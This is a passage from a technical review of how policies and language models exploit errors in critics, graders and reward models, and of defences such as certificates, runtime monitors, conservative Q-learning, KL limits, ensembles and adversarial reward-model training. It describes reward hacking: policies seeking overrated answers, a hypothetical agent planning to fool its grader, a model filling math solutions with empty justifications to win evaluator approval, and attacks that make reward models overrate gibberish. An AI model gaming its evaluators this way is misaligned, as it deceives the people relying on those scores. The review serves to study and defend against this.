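1. It lays a grid over the state space and trains h to satisfy the inequality at the grid points.
2. It checks each grid point with a safety margin large enough to cover the states in between. For the average over the noise, it uses interval bounds.
3. If any point fails, it adds that point to the training data, makes the grid finer and starts again.

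The margin in step 2 is τL_h(1 + L_f(1 + L_π)), where τ is the grid spacing and L_h, L_f and L_π are the Lipschitz constants of h, the environment's dynamics and the policy. If these constants are 1, 1 and 3 and the spacing is 0.02, the margin is 0.1 points per step, which can loosen the bound by 20 points over 200 steps. The check also replaces every reward with the lowest possible one (or the highest, for an upper bound). This doesn't loosen the bound in CartPole, where each step earns 1 point, but it would for the walker, whose reward depends on its speed.

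Zhi and colleagues tested CartPole, the hill-climbing task MountainCar and two small control problems, B1 and B2. CartPole has four state dimensions and the others have two. The policies were ordinary networks with two or three layers of 100 to 300 units. For CartPole and B1, the certified bounds closely enclosed the average rewards of 200 simulated runs from each starting state. CartPole usually took about two to three times as long as B1.

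The walker would be far harder to certify, because halving the grid spacing multiplies the number of points by 16 in four dimensions and by about 131,000 in 17. The method also needs a formula for the dynamics, which must be deterministic and have a finite Lipschitz constant. The walker's foot contacts can make that constant very large. A certificate covers only one policy, so an actor that keeps learning needs a new certificate after each update.

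### Using a critic as the certificate

Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026) prove in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* that a critic can serve as the certificate for some goals, which might make training a separate network unnecessary. A *supermartingale certificate* is a function of the state that is never negative and whose expected value falls, or at least doesn't rise, at each step. Verified barrier functions for safety use a similar condition. In the simplest case, a policy must reach a target and stay there, earning 1 point for each step in the target and nothing elsewhere. With γ = 0.9, the highest possible value is 10. If the policy is three steps away, the values along its path are 7.29, 8.1, 9 and 10. Subtracting them from 10 gives 2.71, 1.9, 1 and 0. This decrease at every step proves that the policy reaches the target.

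Abate and colleagues extend this to more complicated goals, such as repeatedly visiting two places while avoiding holes. They tested eight goals on a 20 × 20 grid where a third of all moves slip sideways. For each goal, they compared a policy that always achieves it with one that doesn't. The value functions of all the successful policies passed the check, and the others failed, including one for a policy that succeeds 83 percent of the time. The result certifies that a policy achieves its goal, not how much reward it earns. The experiments also used exact value functions, computed from known dynamics. With a learned critic, the check would be the important part, because it would reject a critic whose errors broke the condition.

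The check is only as reliable as the model of the dynamics. If that model is learned, a policy optimized for a high certified reward would tend to seek out states where the model is wrong in its favour, just as an actor exploits a critic's errors. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) addresses the gap between model and reality by monitoring the deployed system. The monitor repeatedly bets that the certificate's value will fall by less than guaranteed. If the certificate is valid, no betting strategy can be expected to make money. The monitor starts with a wealth of 1 and raises an alarm when its wealth reaches 1/δ, where δ is the acceptable probability of ever raising a false alarm. For example, if δ is 5 percent, it raises the alarm when its wealth reaches 20.

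In one example, a robot approaches a target in steps of 0.01 and should slip backwards a quarter of the time. If the monitor always stakes half its wealth, each slip multiplies that wealth by 1.375 and each forward step multiplies it by 0.875. If the robot slips a quarter of the time, as it should, the wealth tends to shrink. On a slope where the robot slips half the time, the wealth typically reaches 20 after about 30 steps. The monitor needs no model of the real environment, but it can detect violations only in states the robot visits, and only after they have begun to affect the robot.

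## Penalizing unfamiliar actions and limiting the search

Ensembles and certificates are meant to show where a score can be trusted. Other offline algorithms change the optimization instead. Some lower the critic's scores for unfamiliar actions so that the actor gains nothing by choosing them. Others keep the actor close to the recorded actions, where the critic has data.

### Conservative Q-learning

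Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, added a term to the critic's loss that lowers the scores of the policy's own choices and raises the scores of recorded actions:

loss = α · (average score of the policy's actions − average score of the recorded actions) + ½ · (average squared gap between score and target)

The number α sets the strength of the new term. If the critic could set each score independently, the loss would be smallest at

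Q(s, a) = target − α · (π(a)/π_data(a) − 1),

where π(a) is the probability that the current policy takes the action in state s, and π_data(a) is how often it appears in the data for that state. Suppose the recorded policy takes a stride 90 percent of the time and a lunge 10 percent of the time, the current policy takes each half of the time, and α is 5. The stride's score then ends up 2.2 points above its target and the lunge's 20 points below. Averaged over the current policy's choices, the score is 8.9 points below the target.

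This average reduction equals α times

Σₐ (π(a) − π_data(a))² / π_data(a),

which *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) identifies as the Pearson χ² divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. It is zero if the policy matches the data and positive otherwise, so the new term never raises the policy's average score. Bootstrapping adds up the reductions along the policy's path. If the two policies differed as much as in the example in every state, the value estimate would fall by 889 points with γ = 0.99, so α has to be chosen with care.

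The version that Kumar and colleagues tested most replaces the current policy with one chosen to maximize the loss plus a bonus for varied actions. Training then adjusts the critic's scores to minimize the loss. The maximizing policy takes each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)), so an action that scores 5 points more than another is about 148 times as likely. As a result, training mainly lowers the critic's highest scores.

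Adversarial training of image classifiers has the same structure as conservative Q-learning (CQL), because the classifier trains on images altered to raise its error. But an altered image still has a known label, so the classifier learns the right answer. Nobody knows the true value of an untried action, so CQL lowers its estimated value whether or not the estimate was too high.

The choice of opponent matters a lot. With continuous torques, the algorithm must estimate the opponent's behaviour from sampled actions, and these estimates varied widely on a simulated hand with 24 degrees of freedom. An opponent based on the previous policy worked better on several of the hand's tasks. For example, it raised the score from 37.5 to 55.8 on pen-spinning with human demonstrations, but in a medium-sized maze the same change cut the score from 61.2 to 4.6.

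### What the lower bound covers

Kumar and colleagues prove that, for a large enough α, the critic's average score for the policy's actions in any recorded state is no higher than the policy's true value there. Single actions can still score too high. In the example, the algorithm pushes the stride's score above the target.

The proof assumes that every action has some chance of appearing in the data. With continuous torques, nearly all actions are absent from any dataset, so their scores depend on how the network generalizes. Kumar and colleagues extend the result to linear critics and, using the neural tangent kernel, to some neural networks, but leave a rigorous analysis of deep networks to later work.

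The value of α must also be large enough for the penalty to outweigh sampling error. As the policy approaches the data, the penalty shrinks toward zero but the sampling error remains, so the required α rises.

Finally, the version with the opponent needs a policy that changes slowly. If the actor changes faster than the critic, it can reach actions whose scores the critic hasn't yet lowered. Kumar and colleagues therefore gave the actor a learning rate between a third and a tenth of the critic's. The guarantee thus applies to an actor that trains alongside the critic, but not to a stronger optimizer, such as exact maximization, applied later to the finished critic.

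### How well it works

Kumar and colleagues compared CQL with SAC, with plain imitation, and with two algorithms, BEAR and BRAC, that keep the policy statistically close to the recorded one. These are some of the scores on D4RL, where an expert scores about 100 on the robot tasks:

| Dataset | SAC | Imitation | Best of BEAR and BRAC | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, random | 11.3 | 9.8 | 12.0 | 10.8 |
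| Walker2d, medium | 0.9 | 6.6 | 81.3 | 79.2 |
| Hopper, random and expert | 5.6 | 10.1 | 11.1 | 110.5 |
| Walker2d, random and expert | 0.8 | 0.7 | 2.7 | 91.1 |
| Antmaze, medium, play | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 61.2 |
| Antmaze, large, play | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 15.8 |

CQL had a large advantage on mixed data and in the mazes, where an algorithm must combine parts of different runs. It had little or no advantage on data from a single policy. On one set of robot-hand data, imitation scored 56.9 and the better version of CQL scored only 40.3.

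The critics' errors differed even more than the returns did. Kumar and colleagues compared the average value that each critic predicted for its own policy with the policy's actual discounted return. The ensembles in this table use the lowest of their members' scores:

| Hopper data | CQL | Ensemble of 2 | Ensemble of 20 | BEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | −7 | 26 trillion | 885,000 | 4 |
| Mixed | −11 | 15 million | 2,470 | 1,399 |
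| Medium and expert | −43 | 3.7 million | 24,050 | 66 |

Only CQL underestimated the return on all three datasets, as the theory predicts. When Kumar and colleagues removed the part of the loss that raises the estimated values of recorded actions, the underestimates became 2 to 21 times as large. BEAR's results show that a critic can overestimate even when the algorithm keeps the policy near the data. The ensembles' large errors fit An and colleagues' later finding that some Hopper datasets need hundreds of critics.

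An and colleagues' ensembles later beat CQL on the robot datasets, and Ghasemipour and colleagues' beat it by a wide margin in the large mazes. More recently, Mou, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Generative Auto-Bidding with Offline Reward Evaluation and Policy Search*, tested nine methods of bidding for online ads on behalf of 30 simulated advertisers. CQL ranked sixth with a budget of 1,500 yuan and last with budgets of 2,000 and 3,000 yuan. At 3,000, the paper's new method won ads worth 17 percent more than CQL did. This is one application, tested by the developers of a competing method, and the results don't include the variation between runs. Still, they suggest that CQL is now better treated as a baseline than as the best available offline method.

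### Keeping the policy near the data

Kumar and colleagues also prove that optimizing against CQL's scores amounts to maximizing the return estimated from the data, minus a penalty for departing from the policy that generated the data. Other algorithms leave the critic unchanged and apply such a penalty directly to the actor.

TD3+BC, the algorithm that failed on mixed data until Gao and colleagues limited the critic's slope, uses the simplest version. Its actor μ is trained to maximize

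λQ(s, μ(s)) − ‖μ(s) − a‖²,

where a is the recorded action and λ sets the weight of the critic's score. If the critic's slope near a has length g and doesn't change, the best action lies at a distance of λg/2 from a. With λ = 0.1, a slope of 3 points per unit of torque moves the action by 0.15 and a slope of 30 moves it by 1.5. The size of the search set therefore depends on the critic. If an error makes the slope steep, the actor can go much further from the data, which is just where the critic is least reliable. Gao and colleagues saw this happen on their mixed datasets.

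The squared distance also works badly where the data contain two good actions. If half of the records in some situation use a knee torque of −0.8 and half use 0.8, the imitation term pulls the actor toward 0, a torque that may never have been used in that situation.

A penalty on probabilities avoids this averaging. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of a policy from the recorded one is

KL = Σₐ π(a) · log(π(a)/π_data(a)).

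If the actor maximizes its expected score minus w times this divergence, its best policy is

π(a) ∝ π_data(a) · exp(Q(s, a)/w).

This is also the formula for the opponent in CQL, with a uniform distribution in place of the data. An action that never appears in the data keeps a probability of zero, however high its score, but a rare action can become common if the critic overrates it. With w = 5, overrating an action by 20 points multiplies its weight by 55, so an action that makes up 0.1 percent of the data rises to about 5 percent of the policy's choices. If the critic overrates it by 50 points, it rises to about 96 percent.

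A fixed limit on the KL divergence, which developers of language models also use, gives a firmer guarantee. For a single decision, the policy's average error can exceed the average error on the data by at most the range of the errors times √(KL/2). If the errors lie between −50 and 50 points, the increase is at most 10 points with a limit of 0.02 and 50 points with a limit of 0.5.

Another approach is to train a model of the recorded actions, sample candidates from it and let the critic choose among them. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup's offline algorithm BCQ does this and also makes small learned adjustments to the candidates. Without the adjustments, the method is best-of-N. MolmoAct2 collapsed even though every candidate came from the unmodified policy, so sampling from familiar behaviour isn't enough.

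### The price of poor data

All these limits keep the policy near recorded behaviour, even when that behaviour is bad. If a good action makes up one in a thousand of the model's samples, a search over ten candidates has about a 1 percent chance of including it. Raising that chance to 50 percent takes about 700 candidates, but searching over more candidates also makes it more likely that the policy picks an action whose value the critic overestimates.

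The same problem affects CQL. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* reports that CQL's performance on Walker2d and HalfCheetah fell as the share of random records in expert data rose. The divergence formula may explain this. For a policy that always takes the same action in a state, the reduction is α(1/p − 1), where p is that action's share of the data, so the reduction grows as random records make the expert's action rarer. Suppose the expert always picks one of ten actions and the random policy picks any of them with equal probability. The reduction for copying the expert is then 0.1α if 10 percent of the records are random, 0.8α if half are, and 4.3α if 90 percent are.

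Conservatism may not help when the data is purely random. On Hopper, CQL scored 10.8 and SAC, whose only offline protection is its two critics, scored 11.3.

Methods that need a model of the recorded policy also have difficulty when the data mix several policies, which are hard to model together. Kumar and colleagues suggest that this limits methods such as BEAR, which scored 106.1 on expert Walker2d data but 1.9 on a mixture of random and expert data. CQL doesn't need such a model, but it requires choosing α, and its results can be hard to predict. On the Atari game Asterix, it scored 592 with 1 percent of the available records and 156 with 10 percent.

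### A certified neighbourhood for advertising bids

The bidding method by Mou and colleagues combines a KL limit with an evaluator whose slope is limited. The system spends an advertiser's daily budget, adjusting its bids every 15 minutes. A planner network writes a spending schedule for the day's 96 periods, and a separate controller sets bids to follow it. The evaluator predicts the schedule's quality, which is the total value of the ads won divided by the budget. It learned from the known results of recorded schedules, without bootstrapping, so it is more like a reward model than a critic.

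The planner can produce a schedule for any requested quality. It first learns to imitate recorded schedules. Further training then raises the evaluator's score for the schedules it produces when the requested quality is slightly above the best on record. Two penalties restrict this further training, one for imitating the records badly and one for changing the schedule too much when the requested quality changes slightly.

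Mou and colleagues prove that the evaluator's average error on the planner's schedules is at most

e₀ + (L₁ + L₂) · [(1 + ε) · y_max · L_p + √δ].

Here e₀ is the evaluator's average error on the data, and L₁ and L₂ are the Lipschitz constants of the evaluator and of the true quality. The best recorded quality is y_max, and ε is the fraction by which the request exceeds it. L_p limits how fast the schedule changes with the request, and δ limits the KL divergence from the recorded schedules. This is the distance bound for smooth critics, where the expression in square brackets limits the average distance from the data. Mou and colleagues conclude that the planner stays within a "certified neighborhood" of good recorded schedules.

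The paper derives a limit on L₂, whereas most work on smooth evaluators assumes one. Raising the bids wins more ads, and each extra yuan buys at most R_m of value, where R_m is the highest return on any single ad. Two schedules with similar spending must therefore have similar value. But the proof compares schedules that face the same ads at the same prices. The evaluator's data come from thousands of advertisers, and the same spending may buy much less on a day when competitors bid more. The bound also assumes that the controller carries out the planned schedule.

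Training does not guarantee the other terms, because it enforces the limits on the evaluator and the planner only through penalties, which a network can violate if doing so raises its score enough. To check the limits, Mou and colleagues estimated Lipschitz constants from 8,000 sampled pairs of schedules. The evaluator's constant was 2.2, compared with 1.62 for the true quality, and the planner's was 0.56 instead of 0.50. They consider this close enough, but sampled pairs give only a lower bound on a Lipschitz constant.

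The figure of 1.62 is also an estimate from data. The proved limit is √96 · R_m, or about 9.8 times the highest return on a single ad. Sales in the live tests averaged three to six times spending, which would put the proved limit at 29 or more. Unless the published constants use different scales, the certified neighbourhood also seems to contain every possible schedule, so it restricts nothing. If y_max is at least 3 and L_p is 0.56, the first term in the square brackets is at least 1.7, but the paper proves that no two schedules are more than √2, or about 1.4, apart.

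The method nevertheless raised sales in tests on the shopping site Taobao, which covered 6,000 advertisers and lasted 19 days. Sales were 3.0 percent higher than with DiffBid, an earlier planner that only imitates, while spending was 1.1 percent higher. Mou and colleagues also removed each penalty separately for eight days. With the KL penalty, sales were 1.1 percent higher than without it, but spending was also 1.0 percent higher, so the return per yuan hardly changed. The penalty on the planner's sensitivity brought 1.8 percent more sales for 0.8 percent more spending. In examples without either penalty, the planner spent the budget too quickly or left much of it unused.

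The evaluator correctly ranked 75.1 percent of pairs of held-out schedules, close to the 77.4 percent it ranked correctly in its training data. The held-out schedules are recorded schedules from the same dataset, although Mou and colleagues call them out-of-distribution. The result is therefore weak evidence of the evaluator's accuracy on new schedules that the planner generates to get a high score.

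### Turner's argument against seeking high evaluations

Penalties and limits make it harder for a policy to exploit an evaluator's errors. Alex Turner and Garrett Baker (2022), in *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*, argue that designers of future AI agents shouldn't give them a reason to exploit such errors at all. In the design they criticize, an *actor* proposes plans and a *grader* rates them, for example by predicting how many diamonds each plan will produce. If the actor aims for high ratings rather than diamonds, it will pass over a plan that produces diamonds whenever it finds another that the grader mistakenly rates higher.

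They illustrate this with a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. She can make him care about working hard, or about plans that she would rate as hard work. At first both versions of the boy behave alike. As the second boy gets cleverer, he notices that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher and unconsciously gives higher ratings to plans that involve the gym. Eventually he finds a plan that has nothing to do with work but that, according to his model of her, she would rate at ten million. The first boy has no reason to look for such a plan, because he cares about the work and not about her rating.

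Turner and Baker describe this as an extreme case of the optimizer's curse. The number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length, so a thorough search will include plans that exploit almost any flaw in the grader. A simpler goal doesn't help, because a grader that scores plans for planting flowers would have the same weakness. They infer that the difficulty comes from the design rather than the complexity of human values.

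The argument is about agents whose main or only goal is a high rating. Training an agent with grades doesn't necessarily give it that goal. A follow-up, *Don't align agents to evaluations of plans* (Turner, 2022), gives the example of an agent that gets a reward whenever it touches a diamond. The rewards shape how the agent makes decisions, but the agent needn't end up caring about rewards. An agent can also rate its options without having a high rating as its goal. Someone who thinks of five ways to spend the day and picks the one that sounds most fun still wants to have fun. The argument applies even if the agent doesn't tamper with anything, since the grader can be a mathematical function inside the agent's own planning.

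Turner is about 95 percent confident that nobody will train a grader that withstands an equally intelligent actor, and about 90 percent confident that nobody will do so even with a grader reasonably smarter than the actor. These are personal estimates that Turner doesn't derive from experiments.

### Replies to the argument

One objection is that an agent's own values can be wrong too. If the developers mistake pictures of diamonds for real ones and reward the agent for producing them, the agent may come to value pictures. A capable agent with that value would fill the world with pictures, even though it isn't trying to fool anyone. The developers therefore still have to make sure that their training signal rewards the right thing.

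Turner partly answers this in a follow-up. Two people obsessed with diamonds may prefer different colors, one pink and the other white, but both would make diamonds if they became far more intelligent. Values can therefore be somewhat off and still lead to roughly the right result. Turner also accepts that the boy who cares about hard work can be fooled, but the boy doesn't look for ways to be fooled. This answer covers a preference for pink diamonds but not one for pictures of diamonds, so whether it holds depends on what kind of mistakes training tends to leave behind.

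Another objection is that any capable planner has to compare options by some internal score. An agent that considers only three plans still has the problem if those three came from a process that had already selected strongly among millions. Turner replies that a sensible agent would also think about how it searches, and would avoid an exhaustive search if it expected that search to find plans that exploit its own judgement. But to do so, the agent has to know roughly where its judgement fails. The same difficulty arises when an ensemble of learned critics agrees on a wrong score.

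The last reply is that milder optimization may be enough. An agent could *satisfice*, accepting any plan whose rating passes a threshold. Turner and Baker object that many bad plans may pass it too. An agent could also *quantilize*, picking at random from, say, the top 1 percent of plans drawn from some base distribution. Each plan is then at most 100 times as likely as under the base distribution, so the average overestimate is at most 100 times the average size of the grader's error on that distribution. Turner and Baker ask what the base distribution should be, and doubt that any cutoff works if all possible plans are equally likely.

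That doubt is much weaker if the base distribution consists of plans that people have carried out, for which the grader may have good data. The guarantee is then the same kind as for best-of-N with a model of recorded actions. As with best-of-N, it weakens with every further decision in a sequence, and plans much better than the recorded ones are hard to find. Turner and Baker acknowledge that the curse varies in severity. A person who chooses among three research projects may pick the wrong one because of a bad mood, but the mistake is unlikely to ruin them.

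### Where evidence from critics applies

Turner's argument doesn't cover DDPG's actor, because the critic scores it only during training. The trained actor maps states to torques without using the critic, and it has no goal of getting high scores. But it can have learned to lunge because the critic overestimated the value of lunging. Building an agent that doesn't seek high evaluations is therefore not enough to protect it from the evaluator's errors. The experiments with critics support the first objection, since a flawed grader used in training can produce a flawed policy.

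*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an article from the research organization FAR AI, also treats training as a source of risk. It discusses helper models that guide or check a main AI system. The main system is more likely to exploit a helper when the helper supplies its training signal, or when the main system has become aware of its situation. Exploitation is less likely when the main system is optimized for a goal largely independent of the helper's output, for example when the helper is a tool for inspecting the main system's internal workings.

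Search at run time is closer to the design that Turner and Baker criticize, because best-of-N chooses an action solely by its score. In the robot experiments, best-of-N was disastrous with MolmoAct2 but harmless with two other models, and small corrections along the critic's gradient did no harm. The outcome therefore depends on the critic and on how the search is done. These results support milder optimization, at least for systems of this kind.

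These robots' searches found errors in the critic by sampling actions or following the critic's gradient. None of the robots had a model of its critic or could reason about how to fool it. Turner and Baker's strongest claims are about an actor that understands how its grader works and plans around it, and experiments with critics haven't tested that case.

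## Learned reward models under optimization

Reward models have the same basic weakness as critics. Policy training favours answers that the reward model overrates, and over time the policy's answers become less like those in the human comparisons used to train the reward model. But reward models don't bootstrap, and they usually give a whole answer one score, so errors don't add up over a thousand steps as they can for the walker.

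The search also works differently because text is discrete. DDPG's actor can change a torque slightly in the direction that raises the critic's estimate, but words can't be changed by small amounts. Most training methods therefore search by sampling answers, so a policy can exploit an error in the reward model only after it has produced an answer that triggers it.

The rarity of a reward model's errors offers little protection in a long training run. Suppose one answer in 10,000 ends with a flattering phrase that the reward model overrates. A run that draws eight answers to each of 20,000 prompts will produce about 16 answers with the phrase. Each will probably score higher than the other seven answers to its prompt, so the update makes the phrase more likely. Because the policy uses the same weights for every prompt, the phrase also becomes more likely in answers to other prompts, and later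 batches contain more examples to reinforce.

### The rise and fall of true reward

Human judgments are too expensive to collect at every stage of training, so researchers often study optimization against learned reward models with a simulated human. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of the human and trained a *proxy* reward model on its comparisons of pairs of answers. They then optimized policies against the proxy and scored the answers with the gold model. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose to a peak and then fell.

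For reinforcement learning, they described the gain in gold score by

R(d) = d(α − β log d),

where d is the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, and α and β depend on the reward model's size and the amount of training data. The curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). The whole gain is gone at e times that distance, or 7.4 times the KL divergence. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, for example, the gain peaks at 1.8 when the KL divergence is 20 and returns to zero at 148.

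Gao and colleagues found that larger policies gained less from the optimization than smaller ones, but had about the same gap between proxy and gold scores. At a given KL divergence, a penalty on that divergence raised the proxy score a policy could reach but didn't measurably improve the gold score. The penalty can still stop a policy before its gold score starts to fall.

A later experiment suggests why the gold score falls. Ono and colleagues trained policies to summarize Reddit posts on the standard TL;DR benchmark, and used a gold model to check the proxy's accuracy on each policy's current summaries. Under ordinary training, the accuracy fell toward 50 percent, which is no better than random guessing, as the policy moved away from its starting point. Such a proxy still produces updates, and updates unrelated to quality will usually make a good policy worse.

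Some training methods fit the policy directly to preference data, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula describes how these methods' win rates, as judged by GPT-4, change with KL divergence. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length changed the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence but didn't prevent overoptimization, and may have made it worse.

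KL divergence is only a rough measure of how much a policy has been optimized. For best-of-N, it is at most log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 1.8 for 16 candidates and 8.0 for 8,192. In Ono and colleagues' experiment, ordinary reinforcement learning reached its highest gold score at a divergence of about 100. Best-of-N would need about 10⁴⁴ candidates to reach that divergence.

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, calculated the highest reward a policy can reach at each divergence. As in offline learning, the best policy π under a KL penalty of weight λ is proportional to π_base · exp(r/λ), where π_base is the starting policy and r the answer's score. Taking logarithms gives r = λ log(π/π_base) plus a constant. The gain is the average of r under the new policy minus its average under the old one, so

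gain = λ · [KL(π, π_base) + KL(π_base, π)].

On a summarization task and a safety task, best-of-N came close to this limit at every KL divergence. Three common training methods, PPO, GRPO and DPO, stayed well below it, so much of their movement away from the starting policy did not raise the reward. The same cap on KL divergence therefore allows a much stronger search with best-of-N than with these methods.

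### How much optimization the data can support

More preference data should make a reward model more accurate and so allow more optimization. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, work out how much more. In their model there are many possible answers, and the true rewards are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. Each answer suits a given prompt with probability p. The data consist of M comparisons, and the policy may move up to a divergence of K from a starting policy that ignores reward. The gain in true reward is then at most

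σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The limit of σ√(2K) applies even to a policy that knows every reward exactly. For any positive t, the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2, and setting t = √(2K)/σ minimizes this bound and gives the limit. The other limit comes from the data, because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM suit a given prompt. The data contain no information about other answers, so choosing one of them gains nothing on average. At best, the policy picks the suitable answer in the data with the highest reward. Since rewards are normal, that answer's expected reward is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)) above the mean.

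Suppose a fraction p = 1/100 of answers suit a given prompt. With M = 300,000 comparisons, the two limits meet at a divergence of 8.7, and the gain is at most 4.2σ. Ten times as much data raises the divergence only to 11.0 and the maximum gain only to 4.7σ. Aouad and colleagues conclude that the divergence budget should grow in proportion to log(pM), since a smaller budget wastes data and a larger one risks overoptimization.

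The bound explains why the gain levels off, but not why it falls. The proof that a policy can come close to the bound uses an ideal proxy, which scores each answer by its expected true reward given the data. Answers that appear in no comparison get the average score, so searching harder never lowers the expected true reward. The fall comes from errors that this proxy doesn't make. A neural reward model extrapolates to answers that appear in no comparison, and may score some of them far above average.

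To test the predicted effect of data, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They drew 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and had the gold model compare them in 300 pairs per prompt. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons. On 128 new prompts, they ran best-of-N with up to 8,192 candidates and recorded the highest gold score that each proxy reached at any N.

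For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2 percent of the variation in this peak and log M explained 99.0 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant. The fits were worse for √M, at 80.3 percent, and M, at 57.1 percent. √(log M) was clearly better than log M only for the larger proxies, and only when the labels contained no noise. With noise that changed a third of the labels, the fits for the two smaller proxies fell to about 95 or 96 percent. The results are strong evidence that returns to data diminish sharply, but weaker evidence for the exact formula.

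These fits concern the height of the peak, not the divergence at which it occurs, so they don't directly test the rule for setting the budget. The search used at most 8,192 candidates, which limited the divergence to about 8. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences and with trained policies to future work.

### Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble of reward models can reveal an error if its members make different mistakes. To test how much members differ, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each one five times on preference data, giving 25 reward models per size and task. On held-out summaries, the largest models averaged 71.4 percent accuracy, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points.

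Reward models agreed much less on answers that one of them had chosen. When one model picked the best of several answers, the others scored that answer lower than it did, especially if they came from a different pretraining run. Two reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed about which of 16 answers was best more than half the time. Reinforcement learning increased the disagreement further, and using larger models didn't eliminate it. Good accuracy on ordinary answers is therefore weak evidence of how a reward model will rank the answers a policy finds by optimizing against it.

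Combining reward models takes care because only the differences between one model's scores for the same prompt are meaningful. If one model scores every answer to a prompt 10 points higher than another does, the minimum of the two scores always comes from the same model. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a small training penalty that keeps the scores for each pair of answers centred near zero, then tried combining scores by the mean, the median, the minimum and the mean minus the standard deviation. Ensembles of five reward models worked better than single models, and ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs worked better than those whose members differed only in their fine-tuning runs.

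Policies still exploited errors that all five ensemble members shared. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, and those trained for summary quality wrote ones that were too long. Assistants trained to be helpful overused formulaic answer formats. The members had learned from the same preference data, so a misleading pattern in the data could affect all of them, whatever their random seeds. In the correlated-error model for critics, a new pretraining run lowers the correlation but doesn't eliminate it.

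Evaluators from different companies can share errors as well. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a language model on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, without giving it the correct answers. The reward was the logarithm of the probability that an evaluator would reply "Yes" to the question "Is the answer correct?" At first the model evaluated itself, and its accuracy rose from about 30 percent to over 90 percent, almost as fast as when it was trained with known answers. When training continued much longer, the reward kept rising but accuracy collapsed. The solutions filled with empty justifications and repetitions of the final answer.

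Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the rewards from four evaluators: the model itself and three fixed models from other developers. The reward curve became smoother, but accuracy collapsed again late in training. Because the reward averages the logarithms of the probabilities that the evaluators give "Yes", one low probability reduces it sharply. If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 99 percent and the fourth gives it 1 percent, the reward is −1.16, which is worse than the −0.69 for four evaluators at 50 percent. A wrong solution therefore earned a high reward only if nearly all the evaluators gave "Yes" a high probability.

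Giving the evaluator a few correct answers worked better than adding more evaluators. When the researchers included the correct answer in the evaluator's instructions for 10 percent of the problems, accuracy stayed high. With 1 percent, it declined only slightly. They suggest that these problems anchor the evaluator's idea of correctness. It probably also helps that the model can't tell which of its solutions will be checked against a known answer, so using a persuasive phrase with a wrong answer is always risky. Small amounts of new data about the current policy help critics in a similar way.

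Monteiro Paes and colleagues analyzed a policy that maximizes the average score of n independently trained reward models minus a KL penalty. They proved that as n grows, the policy's true reward approaches that of a policy trained on the average over all possible training runs, and the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If that average equals the true reward, the policy approaches the best result possible with that penalty. Adding models doesn't remove a bias that the runs share, so in that case the policy approaches the best one for the biased reward.

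The rate omits a constant that can be very large. If all scores lie between −1 and 1 and the weight λ of the KL penalty is 0.1, the proof allows a constant of up to 4.9 billion, even though no two policies can differ by more than 2 points in true reward. The constant is large because a policy with a KL penalty responds exponentially to errors in the scores, as it does to errors in a critic.

Preference data also do little to limit the size of such errors. A lead of 7 points implies that people will choose the higher-scoring answer 99.9 percent of the time, and a lead of 12 points implies 99.999 percent. These rates are too close to distinguish with most datasets, but the extra 5 points can change the policy a great deal. Monteiro Paes and colleagues therefore suggest collecting data on how strongly people prefer an answer, not just which one they prefer.

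Running several reward models also takes a lot of compute. *UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026) trains a single network with several parallel copies of some layers, then merges the copies into one. With a 1.1-billion-parameter model, the best versions generally reached higher gold scores than ensembles of four separate reward models, but the gold scores still declined after their peak. The gold model was trained on the same preference data as the proxies, so this test could miss errors that came from the data.

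### Training on adversarial answers

Another approach is to look for overrated answers and teach the reward model to reject them. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, do this with a method called Adv-RM:

1. They take the reward model they want to improve, R₁, and a second one, R₂, and put both on a scale with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
2. They train a language model to produce answers that maximize R₁ − λR₂, where λ is a number such as 10. An answer counts only if R₁ scores it above the average ordinary answer to the same prompt.
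3. They keep the answers on which the two models disagree far more than usual.
4. They pair each of these with a good ordinary answer, label the ordinary one as the winner, and add about 1,000 such pairs to the preference data.
5. They retrain the reward model from scratch and attack the new version.

With λ = 10, an answer that R₁ scores at 1 and R₂ at −2 earns the attacker 21 points. The threshold in step 2 is essential, because without it the attacker can earn points with answers that both models score very low. In a test with a gold model, removing the threshold reduced the attack's success rate from 93 percent to zero, and giving the two models equal weight reduced it to 16 percent.

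The attack also worked on three leading reward models. The reward model gave the attacker's answer a higher score than an ordinary one, but human judges found it worse, in 100 percent of cases for a Skywork model with 27 billion parameters, 83 percent for a Nemotron model with 70 billion, and 79 percent for a Nemotron model with 340 billion. The Skywork model gave high scores to answers that repeated the prompt, the smaller Nemotron model to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the larger one to answers without punctuation.

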